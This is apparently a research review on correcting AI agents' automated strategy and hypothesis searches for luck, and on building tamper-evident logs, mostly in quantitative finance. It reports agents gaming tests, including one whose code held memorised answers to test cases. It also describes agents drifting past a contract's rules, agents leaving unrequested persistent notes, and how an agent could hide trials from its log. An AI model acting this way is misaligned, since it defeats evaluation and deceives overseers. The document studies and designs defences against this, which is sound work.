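| Best of 80 valid candidates, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Five repeats of 18 trials, GPT-4.1 | not given | 0.15 to 0.29 | not given | 0.59 to 0.70 |
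| All stocks, equally weighted | 1.15 | 0.99 or 0.45 | not applicable | 0.60 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.98 or 0.31 | not applicable | 0.67 |

The planted leak, with a ratio of 35, passes easily because deflation corrects only for luck. On five years of data, even a million worthless trials would raise the threshold to only about 2.2. Gencay kept the leak out of the trial record because including it would have increased V and made every other strategy look worse.

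GPT-4.1's best strategy used two indicators, based on recent price moves and unusual trading volume, to buy oversold stocks and short overbought ones. The spread across trials set the threshold at 1.21, so the deflated score was Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5), or 0.86. On the held-out years the strategy gained 4.7 percent in total, compared with 40.8 percent for holding all the stocks. The PBO was only 0.01 despite this poor result. Gencay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even though its profits disappeared.

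Sonnet tried 39 distinct combinations of features, while GPT-4.1 tried 22. Sonnet's best strategy, which compared prices with their moving average, lost 29 percent on the held-out years.

All five repeat runs settled on the same family of strategies, which trade on sudden increases in volatility. All five afterwards made between 26 and 33 percent, but none came close to passing deflation. Their agreement adds little evidence, because three of the five best strategies were nearly identical and all of them used the same data. Failing deflation doesn't mean the strategies were worthless, because in the 102-trial search a strategy needed a ratio of about 1.95 on the design years to pass, and one with a true ratio of 1 would reach that only about 2 percent of the time.

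Whether a benchmark passes can depend on N, the number of trials counted. Holding all the stocks passes comfortably as a single trial but fails when its score is discounted for 102 trials. Gencay reasonably uses the single-trial score, since the agent did not find the benchmark by searching.

To check whether anything could pass on held-out data, Gencay repeated the exercise with 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, and with a longer held-out period, from 2017 to 2025. The S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53), and holding all 39 funds gave 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Both intervals excluded zero. The Sharpe ratio of the agent's strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23, and this time a PBO of 0.80 had correctly indicated the failure in advance. A well-known momentum strategy gained 55 percent, but its interval included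 zero. A portfolio with random weights gained 23 percent, so a profit on held-out data is weak evidence by itself.

Gencay also tested a human trader's system for gold and counted it as one trial. The system scored 0.85 on 2007 to 2016, which Gencay calls its "development decade", and then lost 13 percent while gold gained 257 percent. If the trader tried and discarded other versions on data from that decade, a count of one is too low.

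### Near-copies

Changing a formula's window from five days to six creates a new trial, but the two versions earn almost the same returns. Counting them as independent makes the threshold too high. Gencay's main search counted every trial in full, which made the test harder for the agent to pass.

One solution is to replace N with an effective number of independent trials. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, calculates it from the correlations between the candidates' scores:

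N_eff = N² / (sum of the squares of all N² correlations)

N_eff equals N when the candidates are independent, because only the N correlations of each candidate with itself are nonzero, and 1 when they are identical, because all N² correlations are 1. In a simulation with 500 worthless candidates, the best result in either direction averaged 3.26 standard errors when the candidates were independent and 0.77 when they were perfectly correlated.

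Between these extremes, the formula can lower the threshold too far. If every pair among 100 candidates has a correlation of 0.8, N_eff is about 1.6, but the expected best result is about 1.1 standard errors, as high as for four or five independent trials. Nikolopoulos acknowledges that N_eff does not determine the expected best for every pattern of correlations.

Others group similar strategies and count the groups, as *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine in this way. Its strategy still failed, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11 and a deflated score of 0.40.

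The counting method can change whether a result passes. In the follow-up study *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gencay (2026) found that 100 trials by a language model amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns. Using seven trials instead of 100 lowers the running example's threshold from 0.80 to about 0.44 and raises the finalist's deflated score from 0.89 to 0.99. A researcher should therefore choose the counting method before the search and also report the score for the full count. A result that passes only with the smaller count is unresolved.

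White's test for data snooping does not require this choice. The researcher shifts each candidate's returns so that they average zero, draws random blocks of days, and scores all the candidates on the same drawn days. The best score is one example of what luck can produce. Repeating the procedure many times shows how often luck alone produces a score as high as the real winner's. Near-copies rise and fall together in every draw, so they barely raise the best score. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes two refinements. Peter Hansen's version detects real effects more often, and the stepwise method of Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best.

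All these methods assume a fixed list of candidates, so none fully corrects for an agent that combines its earlier winners, as the majority vote on the holdout did.

### Lowering the threshold with mediocre trials

Near-copies can also make the test too easy, because the threshold depends on V as well as N. Suppose the agent adds 100 candidates whose scores all equal the average of the first 100. Doubling the number of trials raises E_N from 2.53 to 2.77, but the standard deviation of the scores falls by about 30 percent, from 0.32 to 0.22. The threshold therefore drops from 0.80 to about 0.62, and the finalist looks better even though its own score hasn't changed.

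Gencay proves that an average candidate lowers the threshold in this way. The two proposed defences are to set a minimum for V before the search and never to let the threshold fall. In the running example, 0.32 is a natural minimum for the standard deviation, since chance alone would produce that much variation among independent worthless candidates.

The study put the threshold inside the loop, so the search could accept a strategy only if it beat the result expected from luck alone, given the number of trials so far. Of 37 searches with this rule, each with a budget of 100 candidates, 36 reported no discovery. All 16 searches without the rule reported a strategy. The selected strategies did not have held-out Sharpe ratios clearly above zero in either group, so the rule reduced the number of reported discoveries without improving the strategies found. The one accepted strategy came from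 the run with the best design score, which is slight evidence that the rule can identify a strong candidate.

A version that stopped once the threshold had stayed above the best score for several trials reached the same conclusion after eight or nine trials instead of 100.

### Several searches and missing runs

The trial count should cover every search that used the same data, whoever ran it. If three teams each run the example's loop for 100 trials on data from 2010 to 2019 and the best of their three winners goes into a report, N is 300 and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

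*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how demanding a full count can be. It deflated its planned strategies by all 545 trials in the project's records, and its exploratory ones by 1,620. With only 139 test days, 545 trials produced a Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. Most of the earlier trials had measured other things, such as forecasting errors, so the paper could not calculate V from them. It used the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio instead, which also prevents mediocre trials from lowering the threshold.

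It is not always clear what counts as a trial. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is hard to know which looks at the data amount to tests. Zhang's loop records invalid proposals but does not count them as trials, which is reasonable because it rejects them before any scoring. A run that crashes after printing a score should count, since the agent can learn from the score.

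If some runs are missing, the correct N is unknown. *QuantCortex* (2026), which describes a system for auditing backtests, lacked a complete history, so it reports results only for the strategies in its study and does not claim to correct for the search. Researchers can instead calculate the largest number of trials at which a result would still pass a chosen threshold. In the running example, assuming normal returns, a ratio of 1.2 reaches a deflated score of 0.95 only if there were at most about 36 trials. For a ratio of 1.5, the limit is nearly 600. Readers can then judge whether the real number was likely to be higher.

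Missing runs can also distort V. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimated it from seven variants, the only ones that could be rerun, and called the result an approximation. A standard deviation estimated from seven independent values is typically off by almost 30 percent, and so is the threshold. If the missing runs are the ones that did badly, V will be too small and the test too lenient.

Some studies estimate N, the number of trials, from memory. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 on 756 days of Chinese stock data after roughly 50 configurations. It gives a Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.93 and a deflated score of 0.978, but those inputs produce a score of about 0.88, which would not pass at 0.95. Readers can find such errors when a study publishes N, V (the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials), T (the number of returns),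 the skewness and the kurtosis.

### Fixed hurdles and discounts

A simpler rule is to require a t-statistic above 3, whatever the number of trials. Gencay's follow-up mentions an agent-based system for factor investing that uses this rule. The threshold corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 on ten years of data and 1.5 on four. The rule's error rate still depends on how long the agent searches.

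| Independent worthless trials | Chance that at least one exceeds t = 3 | Bonferroni hurdle for t at 5 percent | t needed for a deflated score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 33% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

A fixed hurdle of 3 is too strict for one pre-registered hypothesis and too lenient for a loop that runs overnight. If the loop also accepts formulas that work in the opposite direction from the one proposed, the chances in the second column nearly double for small searches. The hurdle is still a useful minimum when the number of trials is unknown, and adding mediocre trials cannot lower it.

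*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) instead reduces the Sharpe ratio. The method converts the ratio to a p-value, corrects the p-value for the number of tests, and converts the result back into a smaller ratio. With 100 tests, ten years of data and the Bonferroni correction, a ratio of 1.0 falls to 0.45 (a 55 percent discount), 1.2 to 0.77, and 2.0 to 1.76 (a 12 percent discount). Halving every reported ratio, a common rule of thumb, would therefore discount weak results too little and strong ones too much. Researchers using the method still have to judge the number of tests.

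### False discoveries outside finance

The corrections for a single winner limit the chance of even one false result. A loop meant to return many findings can use a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. Gencay recommends controlling this rate when agents rank scientific hypotheses, with every hypothesis the agent scored included in the calculation.

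The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, works as follows for N hypotheses and a permitted rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with qk/N.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than qk/N, and accept the first k hypotheses.

Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas for improving a machine-learning model, and the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.009. At a false discovery rate of 10 percent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets their limits at 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. It accepts the first three ideas if none of the later p-values meets its limit. A Bonferroni correction at 10 percent would accept only the first. If the agent hid 50 failed ideas and reported only 50 tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits would double, and the fourth p-value would miss its limit by 0.001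 instead of 0.005.

Gencay suggests testing a coding agent's final patch on a hidden test set and taking into account how many patches the agent scored on the visible tests when judging the result. Gencay has not tested this approach outside finance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method needs the full list of p-values, so it suits a loop that tests a fixed number of hypotheses and then stops. A continuing search can use a method such as alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of permitted error, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. Gencay's follow-up tried a stopping rule of this type but claims no guarantee for it, because the candidates were not independent and the loop scored them all on the same data.

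## Keeping a round-by-round log that can be checked later

Corrections for luck need the number of trials, and some also need each trial's returns. Researchers who estimate these afterwards often get them wrong, so the loop should record them as it runs. A good log also lets someone else rescore any candidate and see what information the agent had when proposing it.

### What each entry should contain

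The second trial in the running example might produce the entry below. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Trial 2, round 1, 14 September 2026, 02:14 UTC |
| Candidate as executed | rank(−close / mean(close, 6)), traded at the next day's open |
| Code | Fingerprints of the formula, the evaluator and its software libraries |
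| Data | Fingerprint of the price file; latest availability time read, 31 December 2019 |
| Model | Exact version name, stated cutoff of June 2025, all settings |
| Prompt and reply | Full text of both |
| Retrieved material | Log entry 1; no web pages |
| Samples read | Discovery only |
| Scores returned | Sharpe ratio 0.874312 over 2,516 days; skewness −0.4; kurtosis 7.9; file of daily returns |
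| Gate | Failed (requires a Sharpe ratio above 1.0) |
| Status | Completed, not crashed or refused |
| Reason for next step | "Six days beat five (0.81). Try weighting the fall by volume." |
| Previous entry's fingerprint | 7c1e |

Scores can mislead without the code that produced them. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had two coding agents improve a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. Over three runs each, OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. The code saved from every experiment showed how Codex got its lower error. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, mostly memorised answers to particular test cases, while Claude Code's contained none.

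The log has to store the model's reply because the same prompt may not produce it again. Vendors update hosted models without notice, and Ren and colleagues describe tests in which leading models gave the same decision on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. But the evaluator should always return the same score for the same code and data. The entry includes the daily returns because they are needed to run White's test and to calculate the probability of backtest overfitting and the effective number of trials.

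A record of which samples the agent or the researchers had read lets readers check what a paper leaves unclear. In *From Hypotheses to Factors*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) log each candidate's hypothesis, rationale, formula, scores, interpretation and next step. They state that they kept the years from 2024 onwards for final evaluation, and their combined cryptocurrency signal has a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 in that period. But they also rank their signals by performance in those years, and describe the portfolio as combining "the top-performing factors". If the log also listed the samples read before each decision, a reader could check whether they used that ranking to choose the factors.

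Failed attempts need entries too. The log in *ConflictGuide* (2026), a study of agents that improve machine-learning programs, includes proposals that were invalid, crashed, ran out of memory or timed out. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) also logs literature searches, as rows without a score, so a reader can see whether an idea came after the agent had read a paper. File searches should be logged as well, since a logged search for "SDPO" helped Epoch AI's researchers recognise a method the agent had remembered. The logged reason for the next step is only the agent's own account, which may differ from what drove its choice.

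### The lost specification

Zhang's log did not include the specification of an options rule, and the specification went missing before the rule's holdout test. As a result, Zhang could check the rebuilt rule only indirectly. Its discovery Sharpe ratio matched the logged value to six decimal places, and the data's fingerprint matched the one on file.

This check was useful because the log recorded the score to six decimals. If it had recorded only 2.94, a slightly different rule, perhaps with a premium threshold of 10.1 percent instead of 10, might also have matched. Even a six-decimal match does not confirm every detail of the rule. If the original rule had skipped trading above a volatility level that the market first reached during the holdout, a version without that condition would have matched on all the earlier data.

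A fingerprint of the specification would have shown whether the rebuilt version was exact, but nobody can recover a file from its fingerprint, so the log needs both the fingerprint and the file. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also keeps a single program that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling a model.

### An economist's log of 661 experiments

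Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted Karpathy's training loop to a forecasting problem and used the log to study how the agent searched. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro area GDP growth into one forecast. A simple average is hard to beat. A method called peLASSO drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality, with one setting for each step. If a researcher picks the two settings in hindsight, peLASSO's error is 7 percent lower than the simple average's. Shin asked the agent for a rule that picks the settings using only past data.

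The loop consists of four files:

| File | Contents | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| program.md | The contract: the task, the rules and a budget of about 200 experiments | The researcher, before the search |
| train.R | The code that produces a forecast | The agent |
| prepare.R | The evaluator | Nobody during the search |
| results.tsv | The log, with a code identifier, score, outcome and one-line description for each experiment | The agent adds a row each time |

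The search works as follows:

1. The evaluator scores the starting script, a simple average, which becomes the current best.
2. The agent reads the log, edits train.R and saves a copy in Git, a program that tracks versions of code.
3. The evaluator runs the new script on 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016 and returns its error.
4. The agent logs the experiment as "keep", "discard" or "crash".
5. If the error fell, the new script becomes the current best. Otherwise the agent restores the old one.
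6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

The researcher then scores the final script on a holdout. Shin's holdout covers 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025. Shin assembled it only after the searches ended, so the agent could not have found it in its workspace.

Shin ran three independent searches with Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 661 experiments, the agents kept 149 and discarded 504, and 8 crashed. The table gives each method's error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the simple average. The last row is a benchmark from the study that introduced peLASSO.

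| Method | Experiments | Search, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

All three runs did worse on the holdout than in the search, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Runs 1 and 2 still beat the simple average, but with only 36 quarters, neither improvement is statistically significant (p-values of 0.18 and 0.13). Shin also notes that the model may have memorized events from the holdout years.

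Run 2's result may also rely on data that wasn't yet public. Most of its advantage comes from a final step that corrects each forecast by 80 percent of the latest known error. Without that step, its relative error on the holdout is 0.990. The correction is legitimate only if the previous quarter's growth figure was public when the forecasters answered the survey. Shin's evaluator supplies past outcomes by the quarter they describe, not by publication date. Such surveys often ask about growth a year or more ahead, so the figure may not have been available. If it wasn't, the leak would improve the holdout score too.

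### How the log exposed drift

None of the three final scripts does what Shin asked for. The log shows when each search left the task. These are selected rows from Run 3, with descriptions simplified:

| Experiment | Error | What the agent tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.504 | Simple average |
| 2 | 1.469 | peLASSO, with settings chosen by testing on past data |
| 25 | 1.446 | A variant that penalises some forecasters more than others |
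| 86 | 1.354 | Settings chosen by accuracy two quarters ahead |
| 113 | 1.320 | Average over several nearly best settings |
| 138 | 1.253 | 80 percent peLASSO, 20 percent a different method |
| 201 | 1.216 | Final version of the blend |

Up to experiment 113 the agent was still looking for ways to tune peLASSO. At experiment 138 it began combining peLASSO with another method, which the contract forbids. In run 1 the agent moved further from peLASSO and ended with a rule that weights forecasters by their accuracy in the two latest periods, raised to the 14th power after it tried powers from 2 to 20. In run 2 the agent abandoned peLASSO and took the median of the forecasters who had recently been most accurate.

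The contract was partly responsible. One of its instructions is "Do not try to combine with other methods." Another, near the end, is that an agent out of ideas should "try combining previous near-misses, or try more radical approaches". An agent could follow the second only by stretching or breaking the first, and the score rewarded doing so.

The evaluator also allowed drift, which Shin defines as a search that stays within what the evaluator accepts but departs from what the researcher intended. The agent's function was called "select_lambda", after the usual symbol for settings like peLASSO's, but it had to return a finished forecast, so the evaluator accepted any method that produced one. This drift would have been impossible if the function had returned only the two settings and fixed code had computed the peLASSO forecast from them.

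Drift did not necessarily make the forecasts worse. Run 3 stayed closest to the task and did worst on the holdout, while Run 2 strayed furthest and did best. But in the two successful runs, the agent answered a different question from the one Shin posed. An early version from Run 1 did use peLASSO with settings chosen from past data, and its relative error on the holdout was 1.027. Without the intermediate versions, a reader might conclude that the agent had solved the tuning problem.

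Saved versions also let Shin test where a search went wrong, although the answer is uncertain. The version of Run 3 from just before it added the second method had a relative error of 1.020 on the holdout, compared with 1.089 for the final blend. This suggests that the blend overfitted the search sample. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newly downloaded figures, the same two versions scored 0.995 and 0.962, which suggests that it did not.

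Other researchers cannot repeat this analysis for most of the 661 experiments. Shin saved every candidate in Git, but the public archive contains only the logs and the final code. A reader can see that Run 3's fourth experiment had an error of 1.956, but cannot rerun it.

### How a hash chain works

A plain text log like Shin's is easy to edit afterwards. A hash chain makes edits visible by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If c_i is the content of entry i and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then

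h_i = H(c_i, h_{i−1})

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard function SHA-256 and sets the starting value h₀ to the word "GENESIS". The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 fingerprint.

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Content | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GENESIS | Five-day window, Sharpe ratio 0.81, failed | 7c1e |
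| 2 | 7c1e | Six-day window, Sharpe ratio 0.87, failed | b30a |
| 3 | b30a | Six-day window weighted by volume, Sharpe ratio 0.64, failed | 95d2 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry's score to 1.07 so that it passes the gate. A program that checks the log recomputes the entry's fingerprint, gets e418 instead of b30a, and reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the person also replaces b30a with e418 in entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists b30a as the previous entry's fingerprint.

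The editor can also remove that mismatch by putting e418 into entry 3 and computing a new fingerprint for it, say 0f67. The altered chain is then consistent. Rebuilding a log of 100 trials takes well under a second, and the editor can start from any entry, including the first. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still match.

A chain held only by its author therefore protects against accidents and careless edits, but not against deliberate tampering by the author. In the running example, the author would have a reason to tamper, because the finalist, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, fails the deflated test after 100 trials but would pass after about 36. The author could make it pass by deleting 64 failed trials and rebuilding the chain.

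### What an outside timestamp adds

The rebuilt chain differs from the original in its last fingerprint, which is 0f67 instead of 95d2. Anyone who received 95d2 before the edit can detect the change. An author can arrange this by sending the latest fingerprint to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that the fingerprint existed at that time. The service never sees the formulas. (Short formulas are easy to guess and test against a fingerprint, so each entry should also include a secret random number.)

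In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for checks within one organisation. Two parties who agree in advance on whom to trust can use a timestamping service or a public append-only register. A public blockchain is worthwhile only without such an agreement. Neither speed nor cost is an obstacle for a research loop. Recording an event in their system took a median of 48 millionths of a second, and posting a fingerprint to a blockchain after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

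A timestamp protects only log entries written before it. If the author sends one fingerprint at the end of a two-week search, they have two weeks to rewrite the log unnoticed. Sending one after every round reduces that window to minutes. A timestamp also doesn't correct an entry that was false when the loop wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore aims only to distinguish unchanged records from changed ones.

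Timestamps also cannot show whether an author ran other searches. An author could run the loop five times, timestamp all five logs and publish only the best. To make this harder, the author can register the planned number of searches and the opening entry of each log with a journal, a colleague or a public registry before the first search starts.

### Why completeness needs a single gateway

Suppose the agent in the running example has its own copy of the discovery prices. It writes a script that scores 400 formulas, picks the best and submits it to the evaluator as trial 1. The log contains one trial, the chain is intact and every timestamp is genuine, but the agent has tried at least 400 formulas.

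An agent could try 400 formulas and log only one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no check of the agent's own entries can rule this out, because the log would be identical if the agent had tried only the formula it logged. Confirming that a log is complete requires a second record that the agent does not write and that captures every relevant action.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. They modified the software that runs an agent so that its record left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records still passed the software's own hash-chain check. A separate log of the traffic between the software and the model exposed all 28 falsehoods.

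Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps like this appeared in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

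In another test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations. To make sure the outside log was complete, the researchers blocked every network route except the one through their logging program.

A research loop needs the same arrangement for data and scores. In the running example, it could work like this:

1. The price data are on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and the agent has no other source of prices.
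2. The agent sends a formula to the gateway, a program that includes the evaluator.
3. The gateway assigns the next trial number and writes an opening entry before it computes anything, so a crash still leaves a trace.
4. It computes the score, logs it and only then returns it to the agent.
5. It treats any other request for data in the same way, including a chart or an average.

Someone can then compare the gateway's log with the agent's. If a trial appears only in the gateway's log, the agent failed to report it. If a trial appears only in the agent's log, it either never happened or bypassed the gateway.

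Shin's loop lacks this protection. Shin describes the audit trail as "automatic and complete", but under the contract the agent adds each row itself, and it could run any code in a folder that also contained the search data. Nothing suggests that it hid experiments, but 661 is the number of experiments the agents logged, not an independent count. Having the evaluator write the rows would be a simple improvement, although the agent could still have scored ideas with its own code.

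The gateway constrains the agent, but its operator can still run a second copy of the loop elsewhere. The model provider's records could reveal any unreported searches if the operator used the same account. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs and found that they matched the outside log exactly.

### The log as the agent's memory

The log also influences the search, because most agents read it before proposing anything. Shin's contract calls the log and the Git history "your memory across sessions". When a search grew too long for the model's context window, a script started a new session, which read both and continued the search.

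*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had to read its whole log at the start of every session. The log eventually became too long for the model to use effectively, so the agent also wrote and periodically updated a summary of "empirical laws". A summary like this can preserve an error, such as a lesson drawn from the centred average's inflated score. Adding a correction to the log will not help if the agent keeps relying on the old summary.

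*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a log that researchers can use to partly trace how earlier findings influenced later experiments. The log has separate entries for questions, experiments, findings and decisions. When agents have access to a bank of earlier findings, each new experiment must include fields about what they consulted. If a finding later turns out to be wrong, a researcher can use these fields to look for the experiments that relied on it.

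Scores from protected samples can reach the agent through the log even if no gate uses them. In Huang and colleagues' system, only results from 2020 to 2022 determine whether a signal passes. The loop may also record validation results for 2023, which can be inspected during the search. If the agent reads them, it can propose more signals like those that did well in 2023, so 2023 no longer provides an independent test. A holdout result written to the log would influence later searches in the same way.

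Separate runs can also share information by accident. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' experiments, one run read another run's work because both used the same Git storage. Agents also left notes for "future runs" in a persistent memory without being asked. The researchers isolated the runs in their second study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* kept evaluations of earlier runs out of the agent's workspace, but only an instruction stopped the agent from opening the earlier runs' folders.

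A safer design gives the agent only a filtered copy of the full log. *ConflictGuide* does this with a fixed program that turns the full log into a structured history. Each proposal comes from a new session, so the agent cannot carry anything over from an earlier conversation. In the running example, the filtered copy could show every discovery score, one bit for each validation result and nothing from the holdout. The full log should store the exact copy the agent saw in each round. Otherwise, a reader who finds a holdout score in the full log cannot tell whether the agent had seen it.

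## Judging what the log proves about a reported result

Huang and Fan log the definition, statistics and outcome of every candidate in their search for US stock signals. They argue that anyone can use these records to confirm which data, rules and decisions produced a published result.

If a log contains a formula, its score and the test that the evaluator applied, a reader can check that the published number is that formula's score on that test. A log can also expose a false claim, for instance by showing that the agent read the holdout before choosing its finalist. It is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the agent or the researcher may have done something that the log does not cover. Some claims depend on facts that a research loop cannot record, such as what was in the language model's training data.

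### What each claim needs

The table applies this to the running example's finalist, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 after 100 trials.

| Claim about the finalist | What the log can show | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the formula before seeing its score | The formula's entry comes before the score | A stored copy of the formula, with an outside timestamp from before the scoring |
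| The search took 100 trials | The log lists 100 trials | Records from a gateway that the agent cannot bypass, and a check for other runs |
| The features used no later data | The code and the data files it read | Availability dates for the data and for the list of stocks, and a rerun with later data changed |
| Nobody used the holdout during the search | The log lists no reading of the holdout | Storage that the agent cannot reach, and a register of every other project that used the same years |
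| The model did not know the outcomes | The model's exact version | The dates of its training data, or a test on later years |
| The agent's stated reasons guided the search | What the agent wrote | Reruns of the same round with the stated reason removed |
| The result will persist | Past scores | New data |

Hash chains and outside timestamps help establish the order of events, and an independent gateway helps establish the number of trials. None of these shows whether a data vendor overwrote a figure or whether the model learned about 2023 from its training data.

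Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents much as a financial auditor would. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are the agent's own account, internal records such as order and tool-call logs, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model itself, and confirmation from an outsider such as an exchange or a broker. In the studies they reviewed, researchers most often recorded the agent's reasoning and stated confidence, which are the weakest kind, and least often reran a decision on identical inputs. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

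### Auditing the US stock signals

Huang and Fan took several precautions that many studies omit. They banned formulas that read later values, selected formulas using only data up to 2020, rescaled each day's values using only that day's stocks, and applied the same thresholds in every round. If the software worked as they describe, the agent could not have used the centred average or tuned its formulas to the test years.

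Versions of the paper give different results for the combined signals in 2021 to 2024. One gives the Sharpe ratio of 2.75 mentioned earlier, and the version discussed here gives 3.11, with a return of 59.5 percent a year before costs. Luck is unlikely to explain a ratio that high. Even if the agent had tried 10,000 independent worthless signals directly on those four years, the best should have had a ratio of only about 1.9. A genuine effect could explain the result, but so could a leak or trades at prices that nobody could have obtained, so the most important open questions are about the trades and the data.

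The strategy ranks stocks at the end of each day and earns the next day's return, which seems to require buying at the same closing price used to produce the ranking. In their next paper, the researchers add a one-day delay to avoid "an unrealistic same-close execution assumption".

Their results for longer holding periods suggest how much such a delay would reduce the return. The strategy earned an average of 47.9 percent a year, before compounding, when it held stocks for one day, and 36.3 percent when it held them for two. If the two-day figure is the average of both days, the second day earned 2 × 36.3 − 47.9 = 24.7 percent. Waiting a day would then roughly halve the return, and trading costs at the rate the researchers assume would take about another eight percentage points. The strategy could still be good, but its Sharpe ratio would probably be well below 3.

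The portfolio's reported returns may not fully reflect extreme moves. Huang and Fan cap each day's returns at the 1st and 99th percentiles before they fit their models. If they also used the capped returns to measure the portfolio, a stock that doubled overnight would have cost a short seller far less in the test than in reality.

The researchers require at least 252 daily observations per stock, and they seem to have applied this screen by dropping the stocks whose whole record was shorter than that. An investor in June 2022 could not have identified those stocks, because it was possible to check whether a stock already had 252 days of history but not whether it would eventually reach 252. According to the published sample sizes, the screen removed about 1,520 stocks but only 150,000 daily observations, or roughly 100 per stock. Skipping the first 252 days of each of the 8,050 remaining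 stocks would have removed about two million observations.

An earlier screen had removed days on which a stock's price was below $5. A company that listed at $8 and fell below $5 for good after 100 days may therefore have disappeared from the test entirely. That would help a strategy that had bought the stock and hurt one that had sold it short. The removed observations make up less than 1 percent of the sample, so the effect on the Sharpe ratio is probably small.

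Huang and Fan state that they froze the agent's memory and its library of signals in 2020, before the test years. But they also write that after mid-2022 the agent's signals increasingly outperformed those from a traditional method because of "policy reflection and memory updates". A frozen agent could not have updated its memory in response to the markets of 2022. This passage is probably mistaken, since the rest of the paper describes a frozen library. If the agent did keep learning, the test years were not held out. The log could settle this, because its last entry should show the latest data that the agent had seen.

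The paper's text and its table of signals do not match, so it is unclear which formulas produced the result. In the text, factor 2 is a volume shock adjusted for trading costs, which the researchers present as a sign that the agent had learned to allow for costs. In the table, factor 2 ranks stocks by their current turnover relative to their own history, with no adjustment for costs. Four other factors also have different names in the text and the table. Recording candidate definitions should prevent this kind of confusion, so a published log would be especially useful here.

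The twelve signals are also less varied than they appear. After adjustment for market exposure, their returns take only six distinct values, and the table lists some as the same idea from "a different run". To judge the result, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and whether the researchers kept the failures from all of them.

The number of trials is also missing. Huang and Fan mention "thousands of implicit regressions" and require a t-statistic above 3. Among 2,000 independent worthless signals, two or three would pass that test by luck. In a footnote, they describe the selection gate as "a functional heuristic for the Deflated Sharpe Ratio". But the gate lacks the ratio's main feature, a threshold that rises with the number of trials.

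It is also unclear which gate the loop used. The formal definition sets thresholds for the t-statistic and the Sharpe ratio, and a later section adds checks for redundancy and excessive trading. Yet the accepted signals include near-copies, and the combined portfolio trades more than its full value every day. If the agent never used the test years, the missing count weakens the scores up to 2020 much more than the later ones.

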